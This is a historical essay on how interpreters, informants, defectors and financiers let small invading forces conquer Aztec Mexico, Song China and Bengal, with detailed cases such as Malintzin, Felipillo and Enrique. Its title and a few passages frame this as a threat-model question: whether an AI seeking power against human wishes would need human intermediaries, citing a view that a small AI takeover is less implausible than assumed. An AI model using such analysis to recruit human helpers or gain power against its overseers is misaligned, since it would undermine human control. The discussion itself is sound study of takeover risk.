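# Interpreters, Defectors and Financiers: How Local Intermediaries Enabled Conquest, and Whether an AI Would Need Them

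## What small invading forces lacked and who supplied it

Intermediaries are local people and firms who supply an invader with the language, knowledge of the country, skill in local ways of fighting, or money that it could not bring along. Historians also call them go-betweens. A few became famous, among them Malintzin, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for Hernán Cortés in Mexico, but *Go-betweens and the Colonization of Brazil* (Metcalf, 2006) places such figures among many thousands who did similar work, willingly or not.

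Local intermediaries matter because several conquests are hard to explain by the invaders' numbers alone. A few hundred Spaniards set out against the Aztec Empire, and its capital fell within three years. A British trading company took control of Bengal, the richest province in India. The Mongols, a steppe people without a navy, conquered southern China, a region of great rivers and walled cities.

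### Three conquests in outline

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, a hundred sailors and sixteen horses. The Aztec Empire, an alliance of three city-states, drew tribute from several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had as many as 200,000 inhabitants, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage, lost control in the summer of 1520 and fought his way out with heavy losses. He found shelter in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never subdued, and came back the next year with a far larger army. Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August 1521 after a 75-day siege. About a thousand Spaniards were there at the end. The historian Matthew Restall, in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), puts them at less than 1% of the attackers.

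The Mongol war on the Song dynasty, which ruled southern China, lasted from 1235 to 1279. The Mongols were numerous and already held the north of the country, but they lacked the means to fight on water. In 1268 their general Aju surrounded Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin fortress cities on opposite banks of the Han River, and found that his army, mostly cavalry, could not stop boats from supplying them. According to *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch’eng and the Song military* (Hanson, 2004), Aju asked Kublai Khan for Shi Shu, a northern Chinese commander in Mongol service, whose troops built 500 river junks and trained the crews. In August 1269 the new force beat off a Song fleet of 3,000 junks. The cities held out until early 1273, and the rest of the Song state fell over the next six years.

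The East India Company was one of several powers competing for pieces of the collapsing Mughal Empire. In 1756 Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured its fort at Calcutta. The Company retook Calcutta by February 1757 and then decided to replace him. On 23 June, Robert Clive met the nawab's army of around 50,000 near Plassey with about 3,000 men, 2,100 of them Indian infantry, or sepoys. Rain put the nawab's artillery out of action, his cavalry commander Mir Jafar refused to take part, and Clive won with only 22 of his men killed, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*. Mir Jafar became nawab but was soon little more than a puppet. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes and customs, and Indian revenue then helped pay for the Company's expansion.

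### What the outsiders could not bring

Better weapons explain part of this. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts that compared Cortés with two other conquerors of the period, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined Cortés finding 500 local warriors, giving them all his equipment, training them to use it expertly and going home. Kokotajlo doubted that those men would have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did, and he attributed the difference to the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning. He says he is not a historian and offers this as a guess. His explanation also leaves out that Cortés did not speak Nahuatl, the main language of central Mexico, and needed interpreters for any diplomacy with his hosts and allies.

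Cortés, the Mongols and the Company were all *outsiders*. An outsider is a force or agent that seeks control of a society in which it has few ties, little local knowledge and no accepted authority. An *intermediary* is a person or firm with ties inside that society who supplies the outsider with something it lacks. Intermediaries need not have been born there. Gerónimo de Aguilar was a Spaniard, but he was useful to Cortés because he had lived for years among the Maya. Cortés's expedition sent letters and a ransom for him, and the soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo recalled that Aguilar spent some of the expedition's green beads on a canoe and six rowers to reach the ships (Fitch, 2004, *Díaz del Castillo Describes How the Spaniards Found Gerónimo de Aguilar*).

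In *America's Middlemen*, the political scientist Eric Grynaviski explains the value of such ties with an idea from network sociology. People within a government, an army or a market deal with one another all the time, but may have almost no contact with people in another cluster. Sociologists call the gap between two clusters a structural hole. One existed in 1887 between Samoa and the American state of Maine. Few American ships and no Samoan ones sailed between the two societies, so only consular officers and a few sailors could connect the king of Samoa with a resident of Maine. Whoever connects two such clusters has a near-monopoly on the information that passes between them. Grynaviski argues that this gives traders, missionaries and minor officials more power over alliances and wars than their rank would suggest. His cases are American alliances with non-state groups between 1776 and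 1945, not conquests of empires, but he names first contact between isolated peoples as the most obvious example of a structural hole, and Cortés's arrival in Mexico in 1519 was close to that.

Four shortages recur in the three conquests. The most immediate is language, because without an interpreter an outsider can use force on people but can hardly bargain with them.

Invaders needed information as well as translation, since a person may understand every word he hears and still not know what to ask. An *informant* is an insider who gives an outsider information the outsider could not observe, such as which towns resent their overlord or how much food a fortress holds. Xiangyang, for example, supposedly had enough grain stored for ten years, which a besieger would need to know before trying to starve the city.

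Invaders also needed military skill or position, which a *defector* supplied when he left the service of one side and put his skill, troops or post at the disposal of the other. A defector keeps his skill when he changes sides, so Liu Zheng, a Song officer who went over to the Mongols, could advise them from their own camp on where to build forts that would cut off the twin cities' food. A position is valuable only while its holder stays in it, so Mir Jafar was most useful to Clive at the head of the nawab's cavalry.

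Credit is the least visible of the four. Soldiers want their pay before the plunder or taxes come in, and an outsider far from home has no local reputation to borrow on. A *financier*, meaning a banker or merchant who lends, transfers or guarantees money, can back the outsider's debts with his own reputation. The Jagat Seths, the greatest bankers in Bengal, joined Clive in the plot against the nawab.

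### Allies, conscripts and imported specialists

Far more people helped the outsiders than this definition covers. The Tlaxcalans, who did much of the fighting in Mexico, were not intermediaries, because allied rulers like theirs were fighting their own war rather than doing a job within the outsiders' war. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), describes a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before choosing to ally with them. It brought tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food and a refuge to the alliance. Its leaders saw a chance to overturn the existing order to their own advantage. They had some reason to think this would work, because a victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the losers and left them to govern themselves, so Native allies did not expect direct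 rule from Spain.

Conscripts and hired soldiers supply labour in bulk. Restall's article for Oxford University Press lists Taínos from the Caribbean, whom the Spaniards had enslaved, among the support personnel at Tenochtitlan, and more than two thirds of Clive's men at Plassey were sepoys. Together such people could decide a campaign, but another recruit could take the place of any one of them. Captors forced some interpreters to serve as well, but those interpreters knew a language that the invaders did not. In October 1492 Columbus seized a boy on the island of Guanahani, took him to Spain to learn Castilian, and brought him back the following year to interpret.

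A third country could supply specialists with no ties to the target society. When the siege of Xiangyang dragged on, Kublai sent word to his nephew, the Mongol ruler of Persia, who lent him two engineers, Isma'il of Hilla and Ala al-Din of Mosul. They built counterweight trebuchets that threw projectiles of about 75 kilograms and outranged every weapon inside the walls. Hanson reports that Fancheng fell within days. Kublai got this military skill without asking any Song subject for it, but only a ruler whose relatives governed half of Asia could get help this way.

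These categories describe what a person did for an outsider at a particular moment, so one person could fit several in turn, as Mir Jafar did. In the spring of 1757 he was a general serving the nawab while secretly dealing with the nawab's enemies. On the day of the battle he acted as a defector by keeping his horsemen still, though he never crossed the field. He soon became nawab himself, an allied ruler with interests of his own, until the treaties he signed left him with little to rule.

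### The interpreter and the shut gate

Relying on someone else creates what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem. LibreTexts' *Principal Agent Problems* defines it as the problem that arises when a principal asks an agent with different motivations to do something. It becomes serious when the principal cannot fully check what the agent does.

A commander who speaks only Spanish may be unable to tell whether a negotiation failed because his interpreter was dishonest or because the other side was hostile. Suppose he offers a town peace in return for food, but the interpreter has a quarrel with the town's chief and adds a demand for gold. The chief shuts the gates, and the interpreter tells the commander that the chief refused. The commander would have seen and heard the same thing if the interpreter had been honest and the chief hostile. He could ask the chief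 what went wrong, but the same interpreter would translate both the question and the answer.

After the conquest of Mexico, local people complained so often of court interpreters extorting jewellery, clothes and food from them that in 1529 Charles V, emperor and king of Spain, forbade interpreters to take anything from Indians. A year later he proposed that the high court in Mexico City use two interpreters, hear them separately and compare their versions.

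The translation scholar Anthony Pym, quoted by Douglas Robinson, asked how a prince might know that a particular translator deserves trust. Pym suggested a diploma, references from previous employers, comparison with other translators, and what the translator can say about the practice of translating. A commander in an unfamiliar country has almost none of these. Nobody there issues diplomas in his language, the previous employer may be the enemy, and comparison requires a second interpreter, whom he also cannot check and who may be colluding with the first.

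An interpreter also learns a lot about the person he serves. The CIA's *Interpreter as an Agent* discusses interpreters who gather intelligence from the foreign visitors they accompany, and notes that the visitors' questions may show gaps in what their own service knows. Similarly, a commander who asks through an interpreter where the river is shallow reveals that he plans to cross it.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the result. Clive and his fellow plotters promised Mir Jafar the throne if Siraj-ud-Daulah lost, so Mir Jafar stood to gain if Clive won, and Clive had less need to watch him. The remedy was imperfect because a general who holds back his cavalry can claim a share in the victory if the outsider wins, and may still be able to explain himself to his old master if the outsider loses.

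### Helpful, necessary, irreplaceable

Three claims about intermediaries are easy to confuse. The weakest is that they helped, by making a conquest faster, less costly or more likely to succeed. A much stronger claim is that the conquest would have failed without them. The third is that nobody and nothing else could have supplied what they did.

Evidence that an army needed a service is not automatically evidence that only one person could provide it. An army that cannot find the ford without a guide needs a guide, but any of forty fishermen might do. A person may also have skills that nobody else has, even if the army could have managed without that person by campaigning for another year. The claim that the Spanish would have failed without Malintzin is therefore incomplete. It could mean that they would have failed with nobody in her place, or with the next-best interpreter Cortés could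 find.

Díaz del Castillo wrote more than once that the Spaniards could not have succeeded without Malintzin, according to Macmillan's *Individuals in Society*, while Cortés mentioned her only twice in his letters to Charles V. Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press, says the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without its Native allies. Both claims may be right, since the invasion could have needed both Malintzin and the allies. But Díaz wrote decades later and had seen only the campaign in which she took part, so his account is good evidence that she helped a great deal but much weaker evidence that the Spaniards would have failed without her.

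Local help was plainly valuable at every stage of the siege of Xiangyang, but it is much harder to say whether the Mongols could have done without any particular piece of it. Aju needed boats to close the river, which horsemen could not do. Shi Shu supplied them, though Kublai had other northern Chinese commanders and might have sent one of them instead. Three years after the first naval victory, Xiangyang and Fancheng were still holding out, and in September 1272 a relief force of 3,000 men broke through the blockade. Fancheng fell only after the engineers from Persia arrived, and Xiangyang surrendered only after its Song commander, Lü Wenhuan, was offered the government of both cities.

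One can make the same three claims about an AI system that sought power against human wishes: people would help it, it would fail without them, and it could not get what they supply any other way. Kokotajlo concluded from the conquistadors that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. He pictured one such contest as between one group of humans and another group with AI advisers, in which the AI would depend on people from the start.

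## Interpreters: Malintzin and others who spoke for the conquerors

Cortés left Cuba in February 1519 with one interpreter, a Maya captive whom the Spaniards called Melchor. He gained a second on the island of Cozumel, off Yucatán, when Gerónimo de Aguilar reached the ships. Aguilar had been shipwrecked eight years earlier and had since lived as a slave among the Yucatec Maya. The chronicler Juan de Torquemada wrote in *De cómo pasó adelante Fernando Cortés y lo que le sucedió* that Cortés was very pleased to have him, because a man who knew the language of Yucatán would make it easy to deal with the people of the country.

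This worked only where people spoke Maya. On 21 April the fleet reached San Juan de Ulúa, near today's Veracruz, and two canoes brought envoys from Moctezuma. Cortés called for Aguilar, but he couldn't understand them. Malintzin, one of twenty young women whom the Maya of Tabasco had handed over a few weeks earlier, spoke both Maya and the envoys' language. In *Malintzin* (2026), a biography from a Mexican government history institute, Ávila writes that Malintzin offered to translate. Samuels, in *La Malinche* (2025), thinks nobody can know whether she volunteered or her captors pressed her into it.

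### How the relay worked

Relay interpreting is translation through a chain of two or more interpreters who share a middle language. When Cortés asked for a meeting with Moctezuma in 1519, the middle language was Maya. Cortés spoke in Spanish to Aguilar, who repeated the request in Maya to Malintzin. She did not yet know Spanish, and she put the request into Nahuatl for the envoys. Their answer came back through the same chain, so Cortés got his reply after four translations. Moctezuma's own answer took almost a week, because relays of runners had to carry the request inland. He sent richer gifts than before and told the Spaniards to go back the way they had come.

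Aguilar had learned Yucatec Maya, while Malintzin had lived among speakers of Chontal, a related language. Díaz del Castillo thought the two languages were the same and wrote that she and Aguilar understood each other clearly. Ávila believes she had learned both, which would explain why they could communicate so well.

Soon afterwards Cortés wanted to question the Totonacs, who lived on that coast and paid tribute to the Aztecs. Neither of his interpreters knew Totonac, so Malintzin looked for local people who also spoke Nahuatl, and found some. A question from Cortés was translated from Spanish to Maya, then to Nahuatl, then to Totonac, and the answer went through the same steps in reverse. *Doña Marina/La Malinche* (Valdeón, 2013) quotes the linguist Frances Karttunen, who marvelled that "any vestige of communication" survived so many translations.

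Losses compound in a chain like this. If each interpreter preserved 90% of what he or she heard, to use an invented figure, a message would arrive 90% intact through one interpreter, 81% through two and 73% through three, and the reply would be subject to the same losses. A good interpreter can ask a speaker to repeat something, but Cortés could not tell where in the chain a message had changed.

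Tone was probably the first thing lost in translation. The historian Maurice Collis doubted that Cortés received more than a hint of the feeling in Moctezuma's speeches. Salvador de Madariaga, a diplomat and historian who wrote in four languages, thought that Cortés might not have recognised his own ideas by the time they reached Moctezuma's envoy Teuhtile. He also wondered how Malintzin pictured emperors and Christians.

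Interpreters could not ensure that listeners understood Christian doctrine as the Spaniards did. Demands for food were much easier to convey because listeners already knew what food was. Madariaga asked how the Tlaxcalans could understand the virginity of Mary, even with a faithful translation by both interpreters, without giving it the sort of meaning that stories about their own gods had. Cortés had already preached to the chiefs of Tabasco through Aguilar alone, and Díaz del Castillo, in *Personal Account, Bernal Díaz del Castillo*, says only that he did so "as well as he was able".

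The chain shortened once Malintzin had learned Spanish, though nobody recorded exactly when that happened. Cortés wrote in a letter that she reported to him through Aguilar at Cholula in October 1519, so the relay was still in use six months after San Juan de Ulúa. *Malintzin* (Abang, 2019), a student paper based on Karttunen and other specialists, cites a passage in a Nahuatl history of the conquest in which she speaks Spanish in Tenochtitlan, which the expedition entered that November. Without Aguilar, a question and its answer needed two translations instead of four. He had never been able to check her Nahuatl, so Cortés lost little by dropping him. But Cortés now depended on Malintzin alone for every conversation with the Aztecs, and for a time he had nobody who could replace her.

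Moctezuma was worse off than Cortés because his emissaries had to use the Spaniards' interpreters. Valdeón cites two historians of colonial Latin America who think this gave Cortés a tremendous political advantage. Both men depended on Malintzin, but she travelled, ate and slept in the Spanish camp.

### Who Malintzin was

She was in her teens when she joined the expedition, and no one wrote down the name she had then. A friar preached to the twenty women through Aguilar and baptised them, and she became Marina. Within days the Spaniards were calling her *doña*, a title for ladies of rank. Nahuatl has no *r*, so its speakers called her "Malina", and they added the respectful ending *-tzin*. The Spaniards heard "Malintzin" as "Malinche".

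Díaz told the fullest story of Malintzin's childhood, in a chapter translated as *Díaz del Castillo Explains the Significance of Doña Marina* (2004). In his version, her parents ruled a town called Painala, near Coatzacoalcos on the Gulf coast. Her father died, and her mother remarried and had a son. So that the boy would inherit, the couple gave her away at night to people from Xicalango, a trading port, and passed off the body of a slave's child as hers. The people of Xicalango gave her to the people of Tabasco, who gave her to Cortés.

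Ávila instead places her home in Olutla, in the same region, and says Mexica slave traders took her when she was between twelve and fourteen, possibly because someone in her own town betrayed her. (The Mexica were the people of Tenochtitlan, the leading city of the Aztec Empire.) The traders sold her at Xicalango for cacao beans. In both accounts she was a noble girl who was enslaved, but they differ on who was responsible.

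Díaz's account is open to doubt. It has a wicked mother, a lost heiress and a tearful reunion years later at which Malintzin forgives everyone, and Díaz himself compared it to the story of Joseph and his brothers in Egypt. One literary scholar thinks he borrowed from *Amadís de Gaula*, a popular chivalric romance. Fitch (2004), in *Malinche*, suggests that neither Spaniards nor Mexica could easily accept a lower-class woman in such a position, so both may have invented a noble family for her. But Díaz swore he had met her mother and half-brother.

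Karttunen argues from language, rather than from Díaz's memory, that Malintzin was of noble birth. Nahuatl had a courtly register, *tecpillahtolli* or "lordly speech", with its own grammar. Ordinary speakers could not follow it, and it had to be taught. Malintzin interpreted for Moctezuma, so she must have understood it, and she presumably learned it in a noble household before leaving home at about twelve. The evidence is good but indirect, because nobody transcribed her Nahuatl.

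Cortés first gave Malintzin to Alonso Hernández Portocarrero, the best-connected of his captains. After he discovered that she could interpret, he reportedly promised her "more than her liberty" if she helped him find and speak to Moctezuma. She bore Cortés a son, Martín, in 1522. In *Contextualizing Malinche*, a review of Camilla Townsend's biography *Malintzin's Choices*, Wood (2007) objects to calling her Cortés's mistress, since he may have had sex with her against her will.

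In 1524 she married another conquistador, Juan Jaramillo, and they had a daughter, María. She also received Olutla as an *encomienda*, which entitled her to tribute and labour from its people. Townsend thinks she must have bargained for it. Historians have put her death anywhere from before 1527 to the early 1550s. A date of 1528 or 1529 fits best, because María's parents married only in 1524 and Wood reports that María was three when her mother died.

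### What she did besides translating

The lordly register could also cause misunderstandings. Nahua nobles showed courtesy by speaking indirectly, and a host might tell a guest that everything in the house belonged to the guest. Cortés told Charles V that Moctezuma had welcomed him as the envoy of a rightful lord and offered obedience. Restall and other historians suspect that Cortés reported a courtesy as a surrender. If so, Malintzin may have translated each word correctly and still left Cortés with the wrong idea, or she may have explained the custom and been ignored because a surrender was more useful to him.

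In Tlaxcala, Malintzin interpreted between Cortés and four rulers, each of whom had to agree. The Spaniards had been fighting the Tlaxcalans, and Cortés had cut off the hands of fifty messengers and sent them home. Abang describes Malintzin handling a conversation among five principals who had recently been trying to kill one another. The talks produced the alliance that later gave Cortés most of his army. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting it, so she cannot have created it alone, but the two sides needed an interpreter to agree on terms.

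Díaz says Malintzin could speak with "loving words" when needed. At Cingapacinga, a town near the coast, Cortés made a long series of threats, and Díaz remarked that she knew how to make them understood. When Cortés and his captains went to arrest Moctezuma in his own palace, Díaz says, she advised the emperor to go with them quietly, because they would treat him with respect if he did and kill him if he did not. Ríos Castaño, in *Fictionalising interpreters* (2005), counts this among Malintzin's direct interventions in diplomacy. She was giving her own advice, and Cortés could not have understood the Nahuatl.

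Malintzin also helped feed the army. Witnesses later testified that her knowledge of local customs enabled Cortés to obtain food. In the Nahuatl account of the occupation of Tenochtitlan, she stands on a palace roof and orders the inhabitants to bring provisions. After the city fell, she passed on Spanish demands for tribute, and according to Townsend, she trained other interpreters.

People in central Mexico called Cortés "Malinche", after Malintzin, who spoke for him. In *Spaniards Attempt to Convert Tlaxcalans* (2004), another translated chapter of Díaz, the Tlaxcalan leader Xicotencatl uses that name as he presents his daughter to Cortés.

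### Cortés's silence and Díaz's praise

None of Malintzin's own words survive, so everything known about her comes from people who used her services, fought against her side or wrote after her death. Cortés knew her best but wrote the least about her, mentioning her only twice in his letters to Charles V. In the first mention he calls her only "my interpreter, who is an Indian woman", and in the second he gives her name and says that she always travelled with him.

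This silence is poor evidence that she was unimportant. Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba by marching inland and needed the king to see the conquest as his personal achievement. Townsend thinks he did not want others to realise he could not have managed without her. Valdeón adds that a commander would have found it unflattering to admit depending so much on an Indigenous woman, and that Cortés could not openly acknowledge her as his concubine.

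Díaz had less to lose by praising her, but he wrote some thirty years later, partly to answer other people's published histories, and he may have remembered her as better than she was. Ríos Castaño raises the more basic problem that Díaz did not speak Nahuatl. When he says that Malintzin interpreted well, he can only mean that the results seemed to make sense.

Bernal Díaz was more reliable when he wrote, in the chapter on Malintzin's childhood, that "without the help of Doña Marina we could not have understood the language", because any soldier who had watched Aguilar fail to interpret at San Juan de Ulúa could judge that.

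Nahua collaborators of the friar Bernardino de Sahagún wrote the Florentine Codex, an encyclopaedia in Nahuatl whose twelfth book describes the conquest from the Mexica side. Their artists drew Malintzin between Cortés and the people he addressed, often in the centre of the picture. She has a similar place in the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted history made for the town council of Tlaxcala. The Center for History and New Media, which compares these sources, notes that few women appear in Indigenous pictures of the conquest. Both works date from well after the events, but Mexica, Tlaxcalans and Spaniards had little reason to invent the same story, and they agree that she played a central part.

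The *Lienzo* leaves out Aguilar, although he was still translating Malintzin's Maya for Cortés when the expedition met the Tlaxcalans. They may simply have painted the person who had spoken to them, so Abang reads too much into his absence by taking it as confirmation that Malintzin was the only interpreter who mattered.

### Did she betray anyone?

In modern Mexico a *malinchista* is someone who prefers foreigners to their own people. The word comes from a reputation Malintzin acquired long after her death. An anonymous 1826 novel, *Xicoténcatl*, made her a villain soon after Mexico became independent of Spain, when writers were looking back to the Aztecs for a national past. In 1950 the poet Octavio Paz wrote that the Mexican people had not forgiven her betrayal. Scholars outside Mexico have repeated the charge. Valdeón quotes the translation theorist Mona Baker, who wrote in an encyclopaedia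 that Malintzin warned Cortés of ambushes "by her people", mainly a reference to the warning at Cholula.

The weak point in the charge is that neither the Cholulans nor the Mexica were her people. She was born in a small town on the Gulf coast and spent years as a slave among the Maya. Townsend argues that nobody in her world could have thought she owed Moctezuma's subjects any loyalty, and that nobody at the time was surprised by what she did. The inhabitants of Mexico did not think of themselves as "Indians" with a common cause against Europe. The Mexican anthropologist Luis Barjau says the accusation presumes a country that did not exist, because there were only rival kingdoms. If Ávila is right that Mexica traders had kidnapped her, she had less reason than most to protect their empire.

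Malintzin was also a slave, and Townsend says she had no choice but to obey. Wood asks why people who need someone to blame do not blame the Tlaxcalan soldiers, who were far more numerous and much freer to refuse. Both Wood and Townsend think Malintzin could not have stopped the Spanish advance even if she had wanted to.

Wood also reports that in a 1560 lawsuit, people fighting over Malintzin's estate looked for witnesses who would call her a traitor, but had trouble finding anyone who would speak ill of her. By "traitor" they probably meant that she had acted against Spain.

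Townsend sees some hostility to Malintzin in Mexica accounts from the 1550s. In one passage "some woman" appears to have hidden gold under her skirt, and in another, in Townsend's translation, Malintzin is "screeching" from the rooftops. Wood finds this evidence weak, since the woman with the gold may be someone else and the translation "screeching" needs defending. Still, it would not be surprising if people resented her for helping to bring down their city, even if they had never thought of her as one of them.

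Slavery explains less of what she did later. Townsend herself finds energy and even gusto in the way she helped Cortés, and by 1524 she had a household, businesses and a Spanish husband. Samuels calls her complicit in colonisation but also argues that she took the way out of slavery that the Spaniards offered. Complicity is a more reasonable charge than treason, because it requires only that she knowingly helped to do harm and could have acted otherwise. None of her own testimony survives, so it is hard to say how far she could have acted otherwise.

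The same facts that clear Malintzin of treason made her unusually safe for Cortés to rely on. She had no family or town within reach that would take her in. If he lost, she would most likely have died or passed to another owner.

### Felipillo and Martinillo at Cajamarca

Francisco Pizarro found interpreters before he invaded Peru. In 1528 he picked up two boys on its northern coast, whom the Spaniards called Felipillo and Martinillo. According to Coggle's *7 Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a set of study notes, he took them to Spain the following year, had them taught Spanish, and brought them back with the expedition of 1531. They could translate directly between Spanish and Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire, so Pizarro did not need to relay messages through a third language.

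On 16 November 1532 the Inca ruler Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca, where Pizarro's men lay hidden. A Dominican friar, Vicente de Valverde, went up to him with a cross, a book and an interpreter, and urged him to be a friend of the Christians. Atahualpa threw the book to the ground. The Spaniards treated this as sacrilege, attacked, and captured him.

Accounts differ on how well the interpreter did. The Inca Garcilaso de la Vega, a historian with a Spanish father and an Inca mother, thought Felipillo was hopeless. He described him as a man of about 22, of humble birth, who knew little Spanish or the general language of the Incas and repeated things "like a parrot". Felipillo reportedly turned the Trinity, one God in three persons, into three gods plus one, making four. Garcilaso attributed this to ignorance, not malice. Pedro Cieza de León, an earlier chronicler, wrote that Atahualpa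 understood everything well through the interpreter, and threw the book only because nobody had properly explained what it was. Neither writer was present, and Garcilaso was born several years later.

Francisco de Xerez, who was there, described a largely coherent conversation. Atahualpa complained that the Spaniards had mistreated his chiefs and taken cloth from his storehouses. Valverde replied that some Indians had taken the cloth without Pizarro's knowledge and that Pizarro had ordered its return. Atahualpa said he would not move until they had brought back all of it. If Xerez can be trusted, the interpreter could translate a dispute about stolen cloth, whether or not he understood the Trinity.

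Xerez does not name the interpreter. The Andean chronicler Guaman Poma drew the scene in *Nueva corónica y buen gobierno* (1615) and labelled one figure "Felipe", an Indian interpreter, but he was working more than eighty years later. Some historians think the interpreter was Martinillo. The scene may also be partly fiction. Peña (2014), in *[G]ente es esta de que no se puede tomar entendimiento*, calls the dialogue with Valverde spurious. The University of Stirling's *The Christian Book Episode* suggests that later writers may have copied it from the first account, and that the first writer may have invented it to persuade the emperor that Andean people needed conquering. That page also proposes that Quechua was often a second language for everyone on the Andean side of such conversations, including the interpreter. If so, meaning could be lost even with only one interpreter.

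Felipillo's reputation for treachery comes mostly from the events that led to Atahualpa's execution. Pizarro kept Atahualpa prisoner even after he paid an enormous ransom. Cieza claims that Felipillo had fallen in love with one of Atahualpa's wives and spread a story that an Inca army was coming to attack. Felipillo also interpreted for the witnesses at Atahualpa's trial, and the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott believed his translation gave their evidence a very different slant. Hernando de Soto, whom Pizarro had sent to look for the army, found none, but the Spaniards executed Atahualpa in 1533 without waiting for him to return.

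The love story cannot be checked, and it was convenient for the Spaniards, who had killed a king after taking his ransom. Several of them wanted Atahualpa dead anyway. Still, an interpreter who wanted to twist testimony had an excellent opportunity, because the accused and his judges shared no language.

Interpreting for Pizarro did not by itself make a man loyal or disloyal, and the two interpreters had very different fates. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, later had Felipillo torn apart by horses. Martinillo became don Martín Pizarro, received an encomienda and lived for many years in Lima, although Pizarro cheated him of his share of the treasure from Cajamarca.

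### Interpreters who left or turned

Spaniards under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba seized Melchor and another young man, Julián, in Yucatán in 1517. Two years later, at Tabasco, Melchor deserted Cortés before the march on Tenochtitlan began. He hung up his Spanish clothes in a palm grove and escaped by canoe at night. Cortés was annoyed, chiefly because he feared what Melchor might tell the enemy.

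Díaz says that prisoners confirmed this fear. Melchor had apparently told the Tabascans to attack by day and by night because the Spaniards were so few. They attacked, lost more than 200 men and, according to Díaz, sacrificed Melchor for his bad advice. This evidence comes from defeated people explaining themselves to the victors, and they had good reason to blame a dead man. But it is plausible that Melchor gave this advice, since he had lived with the Spaniards and knew how few they were. Luckily for Cortés, the peace gifts from Tabasco included Malintzin.

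Ferdinand Magellan acquired a slave, Enrique, at Malacca in 1511 and took him along when he sailed west from Spain in 1519. Enrique spoke Malay, a trade language across island Southeast Asia, and in the Philippines in 1521 he found people who understood him. He interpreted in the talks that won over Humabon, the ruler of Cebu. Magellan's will promised Enrique freedom when Magellan died. Magellan was killed on 27 April in a battle on the nearby island of Mactan.

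Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian who kept a journal of the voyage, writes that Enrique, lightly wounded, lay in his blanket and refused to work. Duarte Barbosa, one of the new commanders, told him that he was not free, that he would belong to Magellan's widow, and that he would be flogged if he did not go ashore. Enrique went ashore and, according to Pigafetta, told Humabon how to seize the ships. On 1 May Humabon invited the officers to a meal, and his men killed most of the two dozen or so who came, including Barbosa.

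Pigafetta had stayed on board with a wound and cannot have heard what Enrique said to Humabon. Another survivor blamed the crew's treatment of the women of Cebu. Humabon had also just watched the foreigners lose a battle, and may have decided without Enrique's prompting that they were no longer worth having as allies. Even so, Barbosa had cancelled Enrique's freedom, threatened him, and sent him alone to negotiate in a language nobody else on the ships could follow well.

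In the third case, a Spanish ship carried off the future interpreter Paquiquineo, a young man from a chiefly family, from Chesapeake Bay in 1561. He saw the court of Philip II, lived in Mexico, and accepted baptism as Don Luis de Velasco, after the viceroy who sponsored him. In September 1570 he guided eight Jesuits and a boy named Alonso de Olmos to his homeland, in what is now Virginia. The Jesuits' leader, Juan Bautista de Segura, had refused a guard of soldiers.

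Don Luis soon left the mission to live with his relatives. The Jesuits had counted on him to speak for them and to obtain food, which was already scarce in the region. They sent messages asking him to return. In February 1571 he and his companions killed the three men who had come to fetch him, then the other five. They spared Alonso, whose testimony is the main source for the killings. One explanation is that the Jesuits had rebuked Don Luis in public for taking several wives. He may equally have spent nine years looking for a way home and found one by travelling with priests who believed he was bringing them there to convert his people.

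### How conquerors tried to keep an interpreter

Conquerors usually got their first interpreters by capturing them, because capture was fast. Columbus had brought a professional interpreter, Luis de Torres, but his Hebrew, Aramaic and Arabic were useless in the Caribbean. Captives like the boy from Guanahani took his place, and in 1495 Columbus proposed sending six or eight more boys to Castile to study, arguing that the young learn quickly. Alonso-Araguás (2016), in *Interpreting practices in the Age of Discovery*, traces the method to earlier Portuguese voyages along the African coast.

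New captives made poor interpreters at first because they spoke no Spanish. They were little better as guides, since a child from a small island settlement knew the country only as far as he could walk or paddle. Alonso-Araguás argues that commanders accepted this because they cared more about loyalty and control of information than about accuracy, and because arriving with a local person was an advantage in itself.

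The Spaniards isolated captives to make them loyal. A captive in Castile had a new name, a new religion and no one to run to. But he became useful only when the Spaniards took him back to people who spoke his language, and those people could also shelter him. Melchor fled to other Maya speakers, and Paquiquineo to his own family. Malintzin was an exception because she could speak to the Mexica without belonging to them. Whoever sold her into slavery had put her in that position before Cortés met her.

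Rewards worked when interpreters believed they would receive them. Malintzin got her liberty and an encomienda, and Martinillo also got an encomienda. Magellan's will promised Enrique a reward, but Barbosa refused to honor it when the expedition most needed Enrique. Barbosa might have kept him just by doing what the will required.

Cortés had two interpreters but could not compare their versions, because each handled a different step of the relay. Charles V later wanted the court in Mexico City to make such comparisons. Pizarro had two speakers of both Spanish and Quechua, so he could have had one listen while the other interpreted. Otilia Meza, a biographer of Malintzin, imagined her translating under the eyes of enemies who knew her language and would have had her tortured for changing a word. Valdeón rejects this as senseless, since the Spaniards had hardly any interpreters and could not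 have spared some to spy on the others. Cortés's closest thing to a check was his Spanish page, Orteguilla, who learned Nahuatl, interpreted between him and Moctezuma, and could tell him if Malintzin had left something out.

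## Informants: how outsiders learned what insiders knew

Even a perfectly translated warning could be false. To find out whether it was, Cortés needed someone who knew what the other side intended.

Invaders could send scouts to report on roads, walls and numbers, but scouts could not see what local rulers intended. A commander who doubted one scout's report could send another to check it. In late September 1519 Cortés sent Pedro de Alvarado and Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia ahead with gifts for Moctezuma and orders to study the road to Tenochtitlan. Bautista y Lugo (2019), in *Morir de mala muerte*, describes them looking down from the summit of the volcano Popocatépetl at the valleys beyond and the great temple of Quetzalcoatl in Cholula. They could not tell from there whether the lords of Cholula meant to feed the Spaniards or kill them.

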